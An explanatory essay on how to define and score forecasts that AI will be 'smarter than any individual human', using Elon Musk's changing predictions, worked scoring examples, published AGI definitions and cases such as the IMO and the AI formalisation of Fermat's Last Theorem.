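# How to define and measure "smarter than any individual human" in forecasts of AI capability

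## What the claim says and what a scoreable forecast needs

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a date by which machines will be "smarter than any individual human". The phrase has no agreed meaning. Intelligence covers many abilities, people differ in which of them they have, and "AI" can refer to one program or to thousands. Two people can therefore watch the same machines and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. To prevent that, a forecaster has to operationalise the claim, which means replacing it with a stated procedure whose result counts as the answer.

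### Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has made many of these forecasts. In 2017, he responded to a study's forecast that AI would outperform people at everything by 2060. He expected it sooner, around 2030 to 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

By 2024 Musk expected much faster progress. After the futurist Ray Kurzweil said on Joe Rogan's podcast that by 2029 AI "will match any person", Musk replied on X on 13 March, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." He gave 2029 as the date for AI "smarter than all humans combined". FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reports the exchange, and Modern Ghana's *'AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029'* gives the date of the post.

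In an interview on 8 April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted a different sentence from the interview, in which Musk took artificial general intelligence to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". The interview therefore contains two wordings and two deadlines, the end of 2025 and April 2026. That October, at a summit in Riyadh, he predicted that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything a human can do (Fortune, 2024).

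At Davos on 22 January 2026, Musk told the investor Larry Fink that we "might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year, and "I would say no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. On 31 August 2026 he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would have a "superhuman" command of "anything digital", by which he meant any task that does not involve "shaping atoms". Three weeks later he replied to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timeline conservative and wrote that AI "will beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest".

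| Date of forecast | Whom AI surpasses | At what | Deadline | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | any single human | being "smarter" | during 2025 | 10 to 22 |
| 8 April 2024 | any one human, or the smartest | being "smarter" | around the end of 2025, or within two years | 21 to 24 |
| October 2024 | unspecified (AI matches "a human") | anything a human can do | within a year or two | 12 to 24 |
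| 22 January 2026 | any human | being "smarter" | perhaps the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | 11 to 23 |
| 31 August 2026 | unspecified ("superhuman") | anything digital | end of 2027 | 16 |
| September 2026 | unspecified | "all fields" | end of 2027, or 2028 | 15 to 27 |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the April 2024 and August 2026 statements and concluded that Musk had only "quietly push[ed] back the date, from 2025 to 2027". Musk answered neither of Marcus's offers to bet. Mehta, however, read the same history as a timeline that keeps shrinking. Both are partly right, because the predicted date moved earlier between 2017 and 2024 and has moved later since, while the time from forecast to deadline has been roughly one to two years.

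Marcus is wrong, though, that only the date changed. Suppose a system's total score over a hundred varied tasks is higher than any living person's, but specialists still beat it at ten of them. On one natural reading, the April 2024 forecast has come true. The August 2026 forecast has not if any of those ten tasks is digital and "superhuman" means better than the best person. Now suppose a system beats everyone at every digital task but cannot repair a pipe. It meets the August wording, but whether it meets the April wording depends on whether "smarter" includes practical skill with objects. Neither forecast implies the other, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the other.

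Second-hand reports also change the claim. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reported that Musk, at Davos, described AI as "already" smarter than any individual, which turns a forecast into a statement about the present. Business Today's *'AI smarter than any human is coming by next year'* (2026) changed his "no later than next year" to "Definitely by next year". The Free Press Journal softened the August post to a prediction that AI would "match or exceed" people in nearly every category of digital work, so a tie would satisfy that version but not the original. Anyone scoring a public forecast should start from a transcript or the post itself.

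### The parts of a scoreable forecast

A forecast needs five things before anyone can score it. The first is an event that will either happen or not. The second is a deadline or a probability distribution over dates. For example, a forecaster might give the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2031, with a 15% chance that it never happens. A distribution gives more information than a single date because a reader can work out from it the chance that the event happens in 2027 (20%) or that it hasn't happened by the end of 2031 (40%, including the 15% for never).

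Third, the forecast needs a numerical probability, because one speaker uses "probably" for 55% and another for 95%. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event does not happen, the forecaster who meant 55% has a penalty of 0.55² = 0.30 and the one who meant 95% has a penalty of 0.95² = 0.90. Musk's "might" and "no later than" at Davos suggest a middling chance by the end of 2026 and a high one by the end of 2027, but only Musk can say what probabilities he meant.

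The remaining two parts are resolution criteria and a resolver. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the question ends in yes, no, a date or no result. The resolver is the person, panel or published source that applies them. Both must be in place before the outcome is known, or whoever judges the forecast will have to make up the rules afterwards. The anonymous archive Boys Who Cried AI did this when it marked Musk's March 2024 post wrong by its own standard, performance "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

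By contrast, Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% probability that a frontier AI system will score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by the end of August 2026. It also gives a 60% probability that AI systems will "meaningfully" outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. "Meaningfully" is as vague as anything in Musk's posts, but Khoja specifies that the forecast comes true if AI systems either beat expert human forecasters who work without AI help or achieve a lower Brier score than well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions. People could still disagree about "well-regarded" and "representative", but those disagreements would be much narrower than one about the meaning of "smarter".

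### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to find ambiguous wording in a question before it causes a dispute. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every test result, product release and private conversation inside every company, could answer it without asking what a word means. Because the clairvoyant already has all the facts, any need for clarification points to a fault in the wording.

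Give them Musk's sentence of April 2024, that around the end of 2025 "we'll have AI that is smarter than any one human".

A scoreable forecast first needs to define "smarter". A system might outscore a professor on a physics exam but do worse than her at running a laboratory for a month, so the forecast needs to specify which abilities count and how many wins at one kind of task make up for a loss at another. It also needs to specify how large a lead must be, since a half-point lead on one exam may vanish when both retake it.

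The problem with "any" is less obvious. In ordinary English, "smarter than any one human" means smarter than each of them, so a single unbeaten person makes the forecast false. Musk's other phrase from that interview, "smarter than the smartest human", means the same thing only if people can be ranked in a single order of intelligence. If the best living mathematician writes bad novels and the best novelist cannot do algebra, there may be no smartest human to beat. The clairvoyant then has to ask whether AI must beat each person on a common set of tasks or at whatever that person does best, which are very different tests. The clairvoyant would also need to know whether the human may use a library and a computer.

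"AI" could mean a single system or all AI systems together. A chess engine, a protein-structure predictor and a chatbot may between them outperform every person at many tasks, though none of them does so alone. Even for a single system, whether it outperforms people can depend on how much computing power it gets and whether it is allowed to search the web.

The word "have" is also ambiguous. If a company finishes training a system in November 2025, tells nobody, and releases it the following April, it is unclear whether "we" had it at the end of 2025. The clairvoyant knows both dates but cannot tell which one matters. "Around the end" adds to the ambiguity, because nobody can say whether February 2026 would still be in time.

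Musk's later wordings fix some of these problems but introduce others. In August 2026 he excluded whatever requires "shaping atoms", so plumbing does not count, but he did not specify whether "superhuman" means better than a typical worker or better than the best one. "Beat all fields" is even vaguer, as Mehta noticed, because it is hard to say what beating archaeology would mean. It could mean that AI makes better discoveries than archaeologists do, or only that it becomes a tool they all need, which is closer to what Chollet had predicted.

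### Four terms

Khoja's software forecast comes much nearer to passing because its event is a result on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. The clairvoyant would look up the scores and perhaps ask whose measurements count.

A benchmark question can be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer and still have little to do with Musk's claim. A score above 90% on software repairs shows that a system can do those repairs, but Musk was talking about something closer to general competence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones that nobody chose in advance. Much of the difficulty lies in writing a question that is both clearly worded and about the relevant event.

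These forecasts often use two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI of roughly human breadth and level, but it has several competing definitions. Musk's definition, "smarter than the smartest human", is demanding. Someone who defines AGI as AI that can do most office jobs may expect it years earlier than Musk does, even if they agree about the technology. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a stricter standard than the 2024 forecast's, which AI would have met by being even slightly smarter than the smartest person.

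The difference matters for reading Musk's most recent statement. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum repost of a news item. In the usual sense of "superintelligence", this is a larger claim than the one he made at Davos ten months before, and he made it weeks before the earlier deadline.

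### One human and all humans

Musk has nearly always paired his forecast of AI matching any individual human with a later one for AI matching all humans combined. In March and April 2024 he expected AI to overtake all humans combined by about 2029. In Riyadh he put about three years between the two milestones. At Davos he gave 2030 or 2031 for AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively". *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, a 2026 post in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a forecast that AI will exceed "the sum of all human intelligence" in four or five years.

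The one-human claim compares AI with each of eight billion people separately, while the collective claim compares it with all of them working together, dividing up their work, checking each other's results and passing on what they learn. The two claims are easy to confuse. Morris paraphrased the collective forecast of April 2024 as AI "smarter than every human on earth", which most readers would take to mean each human separately, the forecast for 2025.

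Musk has also described AI surpassing humanity as a whole in two ways, which could happen at different times. In Riyadh he spoke of AI doing what all humans can do combined, which is a claim about performance. Humanity as a whole can do whatever its ablest member can do, so an AI that outperforms humanity on a set of tasks also outperforms each person on those tasks. It must therefore surpass every individual first or at the same moment. In the April 2024 interview, however, he spoke of the total "sentient compute" of AI exceeding that of all humans. The next day, in the open letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus asked what sentient compute was supposed to be.

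If it is a sum, the collective event can come first. If each person counts as one unit and an AI system as 0.8, eleven billion copies of the system add up to 8.8 billion units, more than the whole human population, even though no copy is smarter than a person of ordinary ability. A user on X made a similar complaint about Musk's 2026 post, noting that the summed intelligence of all mammals may well exceed that of all humans, which is "Possibly true but meaningless". A forecaster dating the collective event should therefore say whether it concerns a sum or a performance, and should keep it in a separate question from the event concerning one human.

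Before putting a date on that one-human event, the forecaster has to specify which people AI must beat, on which tasks, and which machine must do it under what conditions. The forecaster then either adopts a published definition or writes a new one, and it is worth finding out how many years that choice alone adds to or removes from the forecast. The next step is to choose tests that measure general competence, not just performance on the tasks they contain, and to decide whether to combine their results into a single number. Someone must also establish how well the best humans do on the same tasks. The forecaster needs all of this before writing resolution criteria that a resolver could apply, picking a rule for scoring the probabilities, and trying the finished question on existing AI systems.

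## Which humans, which tasks and which machine

To call one thing smarter than another is to compare their performance on some set of tasks. Let T be the set of tasks, H the population of people, a the AI, and s(x,t) the score that a person or machine x earns on task t. Some readings also use a weight w(t), the share of the total that task t contributes, where the weights add up to 1. "Smarter than any individual human" has three natural readings.

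| Reading | What must be true of the AI |
|---|---|
| Composite | For every person h in H, Σ w(t)·s(a,t) > Σ w(t)·s(h,t), where each sum runs over all the tasks in T |
| Head-to-head | For every person h in H, s(a,t) > s(h,t) on more than half of the tasks in T |
| Best-specialist | For every task t in T, or nearly every one, s(a,t) ≥ the highest s(h,t) of anyone in H |

The composite and head-to-head readings compare the AI with one person at a time across the whole set of tasks. The best-specialist reading compares it with the best person at each task, such as the best chess player for chess and the best translator for translation.

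An AI that beats the best specialist at every task also passes the other two tests. If it only equals the best specialists, the composite claim can be false, because one person might hold the record at every task and her total would then be the same as the AI's. If it beats the best specialist at "nearly every" task, its total can even be lower than hers. Suppose the AI beats this record-holder by one point on 95 tasks out of 100 and loses to her by 50 points on each of the other five. It gains 95 points and loses 250, so her total is 155 points higher. A forecaster who writes "nearly every" should therefore also limit how far behind the AI may fall on the exceptions.

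### Three people and one AI

The implication doesn't run the other way, as a small example with equal weights shows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person X | 95 | 40 | 50 | 185 |
| Person Y | 40 | 95 | 50 | 185 |
| Person Z | 60 | 60 | 90 | 210 |
| AI | 90 | 90 | 60 | 240 |
| Best human score | 95 | 95 | 90 | 280 |

The AI has the highest total. It also beats each person on two of the three tasks, losing to X only on task 1, to Y only on task 2 and to Z only on task 3. The composite and head-to-head claims are therefore both true. But on each task one person does better than the AI, so an employer who wanted the best possible work on any one task would hire that person.

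The composite and head-to-head readings can also conflict. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, has six questions worth 7 points each. In the British team's results, reported by the IMO Register (2017), the best individual total is 29 out of 42, while the best answers to each question add up to 40. An AI that scored 6, 6, 4, 6, 6 and 6 would total 34, beating every British student's total by at least five points. But the top student scored higher than the AI on four of the six questions, so the head-to-head claim would be false. On every question at least one student scored higher, so the best-specialist claim would be false too.

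### Weaker and stronger opponents

Some forecasts use an easier opponent, such as the median adult. This can mean either the median score on each task or the person with the median total. In the three-person example, the median scores on the three tasks are 60, 60 and 50, which add up to 170, less than any of the three people scored in total. The person with the median total has 185. An AI with 61, 61 and 51 would beat the median on every task and still have a lower total than all three people. A forecaster should specify which median the AI must beat.

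A typical expert is the median scorer among people who do the task for a living. Matching typical experts at every task is easier than matching the best specialists. It may still be harder than beating every individual's total score across all tasks, because hardly anyone is an expert in more than a few fields. Published definitions such as HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) differ partly in which of these human benchmarks they use.

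A team is a stronger opponent than any of its members. If the members divide the tasks and never help each other, the team's score on each task is the score of its best member at that task, which gives 280 in the example and 40 for the British students. Beating such a team on every task is the same as beating every specialist. A real team may do better by combining ideas, or worse if its members hinder each other.

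The human population, H, should also be limited to people working without AI. If H includes people who use the AI under test, the AI can hardly beat them, since they can submit its answer as their own. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares AI with the fastest human solvers of a series of online mathematical problems, and acknowledges that some of the recent fastest times may come from people working with AI.

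### How the weights decide the composite verdict

The composite claim depends on the choice of equal weights. If the third task has a weight of w and the other two split the rest equally, the AI's weighted score is 90(1 − w) + 60w = 90 − 30w, and Z's is 60(1 − w) + 90w = 60 + 30w. Both score 75 when w is one half. For any larger w, Z is ahead and the composite claim is false, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

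A test designer can do this without mentioning weights. If the designer replaces the third task with three variants on which everyone scores as before, and counts all five tasks equally, the third skill has 60% of the weight and Z beats the AI by 78 to 72. Z also wins the head-to-head contest by three tasks to two. The head-to-head comparison therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the tasks, even though its formula contains no weights.

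The composite reading also depends on the marking scale. If a stricter examiner lowers the AI's score on the third task from 60 to 20 and leaves Z's at 90, Z leads the unweighted total by 210 to 200, although their order on each task is unchanged. The best-specialist reading avoids both problems because it uses only the order of scores on each task, but it still depends on which tasks are in the set.

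### Why no set of weights is neutral

Majumdar (2026) argues more generally, in *The Relativity of AGI*, that whether a system is an AGI depends on a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. The distribution acts as the weights, setting how much each task counts. One condition for AGI is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score with at least a set probability on a task drawn from the distribution.

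Whether a system passes can depend on the distribution from which tasks are drawn. If a system scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes when the distribution always draws the first task and fails when it always draws the second. These distributions are extreme, so this proves that the verdict can change, but not that it would change between distributions a sensible person would choose.

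Giving every possible task the same weight doesn't work as a measure, because nobody would be smarter than anybody else. Majumdar notes the known result in learning theory that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every possible relation between inputs and outputs. Giving equal weight to each task on a list that people have written isn't neutral, because someone decided whether to count surgery as one task or forty.

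Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. The same reasoning applies to the gaps between an AI's scores and a person's, so their weighted average is positive under every weighting only if every gap is positive. An AI therefore has a higher total than everyone under every weighting only if it beats everyone at every task, which is the strict best-specialist claim. Anyone making a weaker claim has to state which weightings it covers.

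A natural reply is that a result can still be informative if it holds under many weightings but not all, and the example supports this. X overtakes the AI only if task 1 has more than two-thirds of the weight, Y only if task 2 does, and Z only if task 3 has more than half. The AI therefore has the highest total whenever every task has less than half the weight, a condition that people who disagree about the exact weights could easily accept. The AI also wins under about 69% of weightings drawn evenly from all the possible ones, but this number is less useful because drawing evenly is itself a choice of distribution.

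Majumdar allows for the reply, since a claim may specify a limited class of distributions instead of a single one. The paper's claim that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can overturn a verdict is less convincing, because its proof moves more weight onto failed tasks than the total share of failures the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the AI fails on 2%. Shifting up to 8% of the weight then cannot make it fail the breadth condition. A system that passes with a margin therefore still passes under modest disagreements about the weights. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors", which is fair for a forecast that specifies no tasks but not for one that gives a range of weightings.

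The reply is limited, however, because trying other weights covers only the tasks already on the list. If a fourth task were added on which Z scored 80 and the AI scored 10, Z would win by 290 to 250 with equal weights, and no reweighting of the first three tasks would have shown this.

### Choosing the tasks

Forecasters have several places to get a list of tasks, and each comes with its own weights.

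| Source of tasks | What sets the weights | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | the number of jobs, or of tasks within each job | close to what people mean by doing someone's job | many entries, such as "advise clients", have no obvious score |
| School subjects | the curriculum | exams and human marks already exist | mostly short written problems; little long or shared work |
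| Psychometric abilities | a psychological theory of which abilities exist | broad, and not tied to any one trade | computers win easily at some tests, such as recalling digits |
| Random draws from paid work | hours worked, or wages paid | the forecaster can't pick favourable tasks | expensive to grade; leaves out unpaid activities |

The choice of weights can decide who wins. Suppose the third task in the example is managing people. A test built from school subjects might give it a weight of 10%, and the AI would then beat Z by 87 to 63. Now suppose people spend 60 of every 100 hours of paid work on it, at $20 an hour, and the other 40 hours on the first two tasks, at $60 an hour. Weighted by hours, managing people counts for 60% and Z wins by 78 to 72. Weighted by wages, it counts for $1,200 out of $3,600, or a third, and the AI wins by 80 to 70.

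Random draws from paid work are the best of the four for a claim about general competence, provided that the forecaster fixes the weighting in advance and the tasks are drawn only afterwards. Nobody can then choose tasks to suit a machine's strengths or tailor a machine to the chosen tasks. A forecaster who cares about mathematics, art or raising children will have to add those separately, since they have little or no weight in the labour market.

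Even within one exam, the mix of questions affects what a result means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that people and AI systems find different IMO problems hard, while the score needed for a gold medal depends only on how the human contestants do. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. An experimental OpenAI model solved the other five and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. Epoch AI (2025) argued that solving those five mainly showed a gain in reliability, and that failing the hard one revealed little about the model's limits.

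### Physical tasks

Whether to include physical work is a decision that a forecaster should make openly, as Musk did in August 2026 when he excluded it.

There is a good case for leaving out physical tasks. Most people wouldn't call a mathematician less intelligent for being unable to plaster a wall, and tests on a computer are much cheaper to run. But some skills that people regard as intelligent involve the hands, such as examining a patient or finding the fault in an engine. A forecast that leaves out physical tasks also covers less of the economy than a reader might assume. The fourth task in the example could well be physical, and it was enough to put Z ahead.

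For physical tasks, one compromise is to let the AI direct a human assistant. The forecaster then has to specify how skilled the assistant may be, because an experienced mechanic will quietly correct a bad instruction. If the AI has to do the work itself, the robot it uses becomes part of the machine being tested, and the robot's grip strength affects the score. It is cleaner to ask separately about tasks that a person could do entirely through a computer and about all tasks.

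### Where the machine begins and ends

The AI needs to be defined as carefully as the people. After the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the capability of current AI isn't a single quantity and varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a system gets and how its results are reported. The term "agent" also lacks a standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own steps and its use of tools.

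The result can depend on how many models the forecaster allows. Suppose three models score (96, 30, 30), (30, 96, 30) and (30, 30, 91) on the tasks in the example. Each has a lower total than any of the three people. If the forecaster uses the best model for each task, the combined scores are 96, 96 and 91, and the best-specialist claim is true. But those are the scores of a team of machines, which should be compared with a team of people. A claim about one machine should require the same model, with the same surrounding software, on every task.

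A forecaster has to say which version of a model counts, because safeguards can change its score. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable declined a biology task that Mythos completed, they would get different scores.

Allowing repeated attempts has a similar effect to adding models. An AI that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If a checker then picks out the correct answer, an unreliable system looks nearly perfect. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compared this practice to several students working separately and submitting only the best solution.

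Studies that compare people with AI differ widely in the time, tools and attempts they allow.

- OpenAI reported that its 2025 olympiad model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, told the public that the organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods, computing power or human involvement, as Scientific American reported.
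- *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) set contestants who had five hours for three tasks against an AI that gave one response per run.
- In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), AI agents competed with human teams and had up to three attempts at each challenge, on a budget of around $3.
- The AI systems in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* could run code up to 200 times per attempt and had no reason to hurry, while the human results were solving times.

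Any of these arrangements may suit its study, but one AI could beat a person under one of them and lose under another.

Cost is the most useful common limit, because it applies to people as well. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at experimental research, plots scores against both hours of graphics processor (GPU) use and total spending. It values a GPU hour at $2.50 and an hour of a human expert's time at $119. At those prices, an expert hour costs as much as almost 48 GPU hours, excluding any fee for the model, so comparing scores at equal spending is very different from comparing them at equal GPU time. On four of its tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts at lower cost. The comparison over GPU time also put the AI at a disadvantage, because it compared the median of six AI runs with the best human attempt.

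### The Fermat proof

An August 2026 project tests nearly all of these boundaries. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected it to take years to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that dozens of copies of its Claude model did this in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for checkable proofs, and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes in.

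The obvious human comparison is Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community effort to formalise the theorem since 2024. He has a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, which estimates that the AI's output would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. But Buzzard isn't working alone. He is also formalising a more modern version of the proof and has promised a document that lets people explore it, so the two jobs weren't quite the same.

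The AI side could reasonably be treated as one machine, because every agent ran the same general-purpose model. The ability to copy itself is an advantage a computer has over a person, as is fast arithmetic, and it would be odd to count one but not the other.

The project's history makes its dozens of copies look more like a team than a single worker, though copies don't automatically work well together. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements still need proofs. The Next Web credited the platform, not a better model, with the success. People can also work on Prove2Me projects, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, so a human team could use the same tool. Agents also checked each other's statements before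 anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as having a wider range of knowledge than any person but stumbling when they have to treat one another as long-term colleagues.

People also helped a little. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as to "push" a particular theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that a small team started the run and that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects and relied on Mathlib, a library of formal proofs built by volunteers. A human competitor could have used those too, so they don't make the comparison unfair.

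The time limit affects the result more than any of this. Thirteen million lines in 11 days is about 14 lines a second, day and night. With a limit of two weeks, no individual could produce a proof of that length, however well they understood the mathematics. With no limit, the comparison would depend on whether one person could finish in a working lifetime.

A second run avoided some of the objections. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave the job to 1,000 agents running an early version of that model, without Prove2Me, internet access or steering from a researcher. The agents finished in 28.7 hours. This run raised a new objection because the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, which divided the route into stages, and with 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved. The agents had up to 28,700 hours of running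 time in total, which is about 14 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

| Rule for "one machine" | August run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy, with no human help | fails | fails |
| Any number of copies, with no human steering | fails | passes, if the task includes the 60 statements and 47 lemmas |
| Any number of copies, with occasional steering | passes | passes |
| Only models already on sale | fails | fails |

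For a forecast about "any individual human", the fairest rule allows any number of copies of one model but caps the money and time for each task, and forbids human steering once work begins. The rule allows copying because it is a real advantage of machines, and the caps keep the result from depending on who owns the most computers. The second run then counts as a win for one machine over every individual at one very large task, if its cost was within the cap. In the notation above, this win gives one value of s(a,t), and all three readings also need values for the other tasks in T.

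## Published definitions and how far they move the forecast date

Forecasters can use a published definition instead of choosing the tasks, people and machines themselves. Some definitions compare AI with workers, some with top experts, one with a well-educated adult, and one with a person facing an unfamiliar puzzle. Not all of them describe an AI that is smarter than any individual human, and switching between them can move the forecast date by decades.

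### Definitions based on work

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

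If "human workers" includes the best worker at each task, this is the strict best-specialist reading plus physical tasks, and an AI that met it would be smarter than any individual on all three readings. If the phrase means typical workers, the standard is much lower. The wording is ambiguous. HLMI also requires lower cost, so an AI that did everything better than everyone but at twice the price would not qualify.

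An older definition has the same name. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines able to do most jobs no worse than a typical person does them. This definition covers most professions rather than every task, and machines only have to match a typical person. The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, quotes the older wording when discussing results that Grace and colleagues got with the newer one.

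Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, which they defined as the point when someone could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, concerns what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

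OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closest to the head-to-head reading, with tasks weighted by their economic value, but it doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform. "Most" also permits large gaps. In the earlier example where managing people earned a third of all wages, an AI could be worse at it than every manager and still meet the definition by outperforming humans at everything else. Because the definition uses the plural "systems", a collection of specialised programs might also qualify.

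### Definitions based on the best people

TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) matches these forecasts much more closely. Sarma and colleagues describe it as a system that equals or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. This is the best-specialist reading without physical work. "Virtually all" needs the same limits on exceptions as "nearly every".

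The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence goes further by requiring the AI to greatly exceed people. Nobody has said how large the lead must be, so this definition is harder to use in a forecast than TED-AI.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a scale called Levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The framework rates generality and autonomy separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow.

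If a million people do a task for a living, a Virtuoso system may still be worse at it than 10,000 of them, so only the top level fits a claim about any individual human. That level matches the best-specialist reading for the tasks tested. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the framework gives requirements for future benchmarks, not tests that somebody could run.

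### The psychometric score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using a century of results from tests that psychologists give to people. The test covers ten of these abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

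| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed these two totals as examples. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% total is for an older model.

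The total depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. But a system reaches 100% only if it gets full marks on all ten abilities, whatever their weights. Changing the weights could therefore move the forecast date for reaching 80%, but not the date for reaching 100%.

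The cap also makes the score unsuitable for showing that a system beats every human. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, and a system that outdid every living mathematician would get the same 10 points. A system with 100% might still lose to a specialist in every field. The score could also understate a system's ability, since one that could never store a new long-term memory would get at most 90%, even if its total over a broad set of tasks exceeded everyone's. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the score measures superiority to every human. They set out to define human-level AI, and they exclude physical skills and specialised economic know-how.

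### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, whose forecast about science Musk called conservative, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system uses what it already knows and a limited amount of practice to gain skill at tasks unlike those it has met. If two players reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they perform equally well, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The human comparison is an ordinary person who has never seen the task before.

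None of the three readings captures this, because s(x,t) measures how well someone did, not how much they practiced. A forecaster could adapt them by letting s(x,t) be the score on a new task after, say, an hour of practice. The composite reading would then measure who learns best across many tasks. Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, cover a narrower range.

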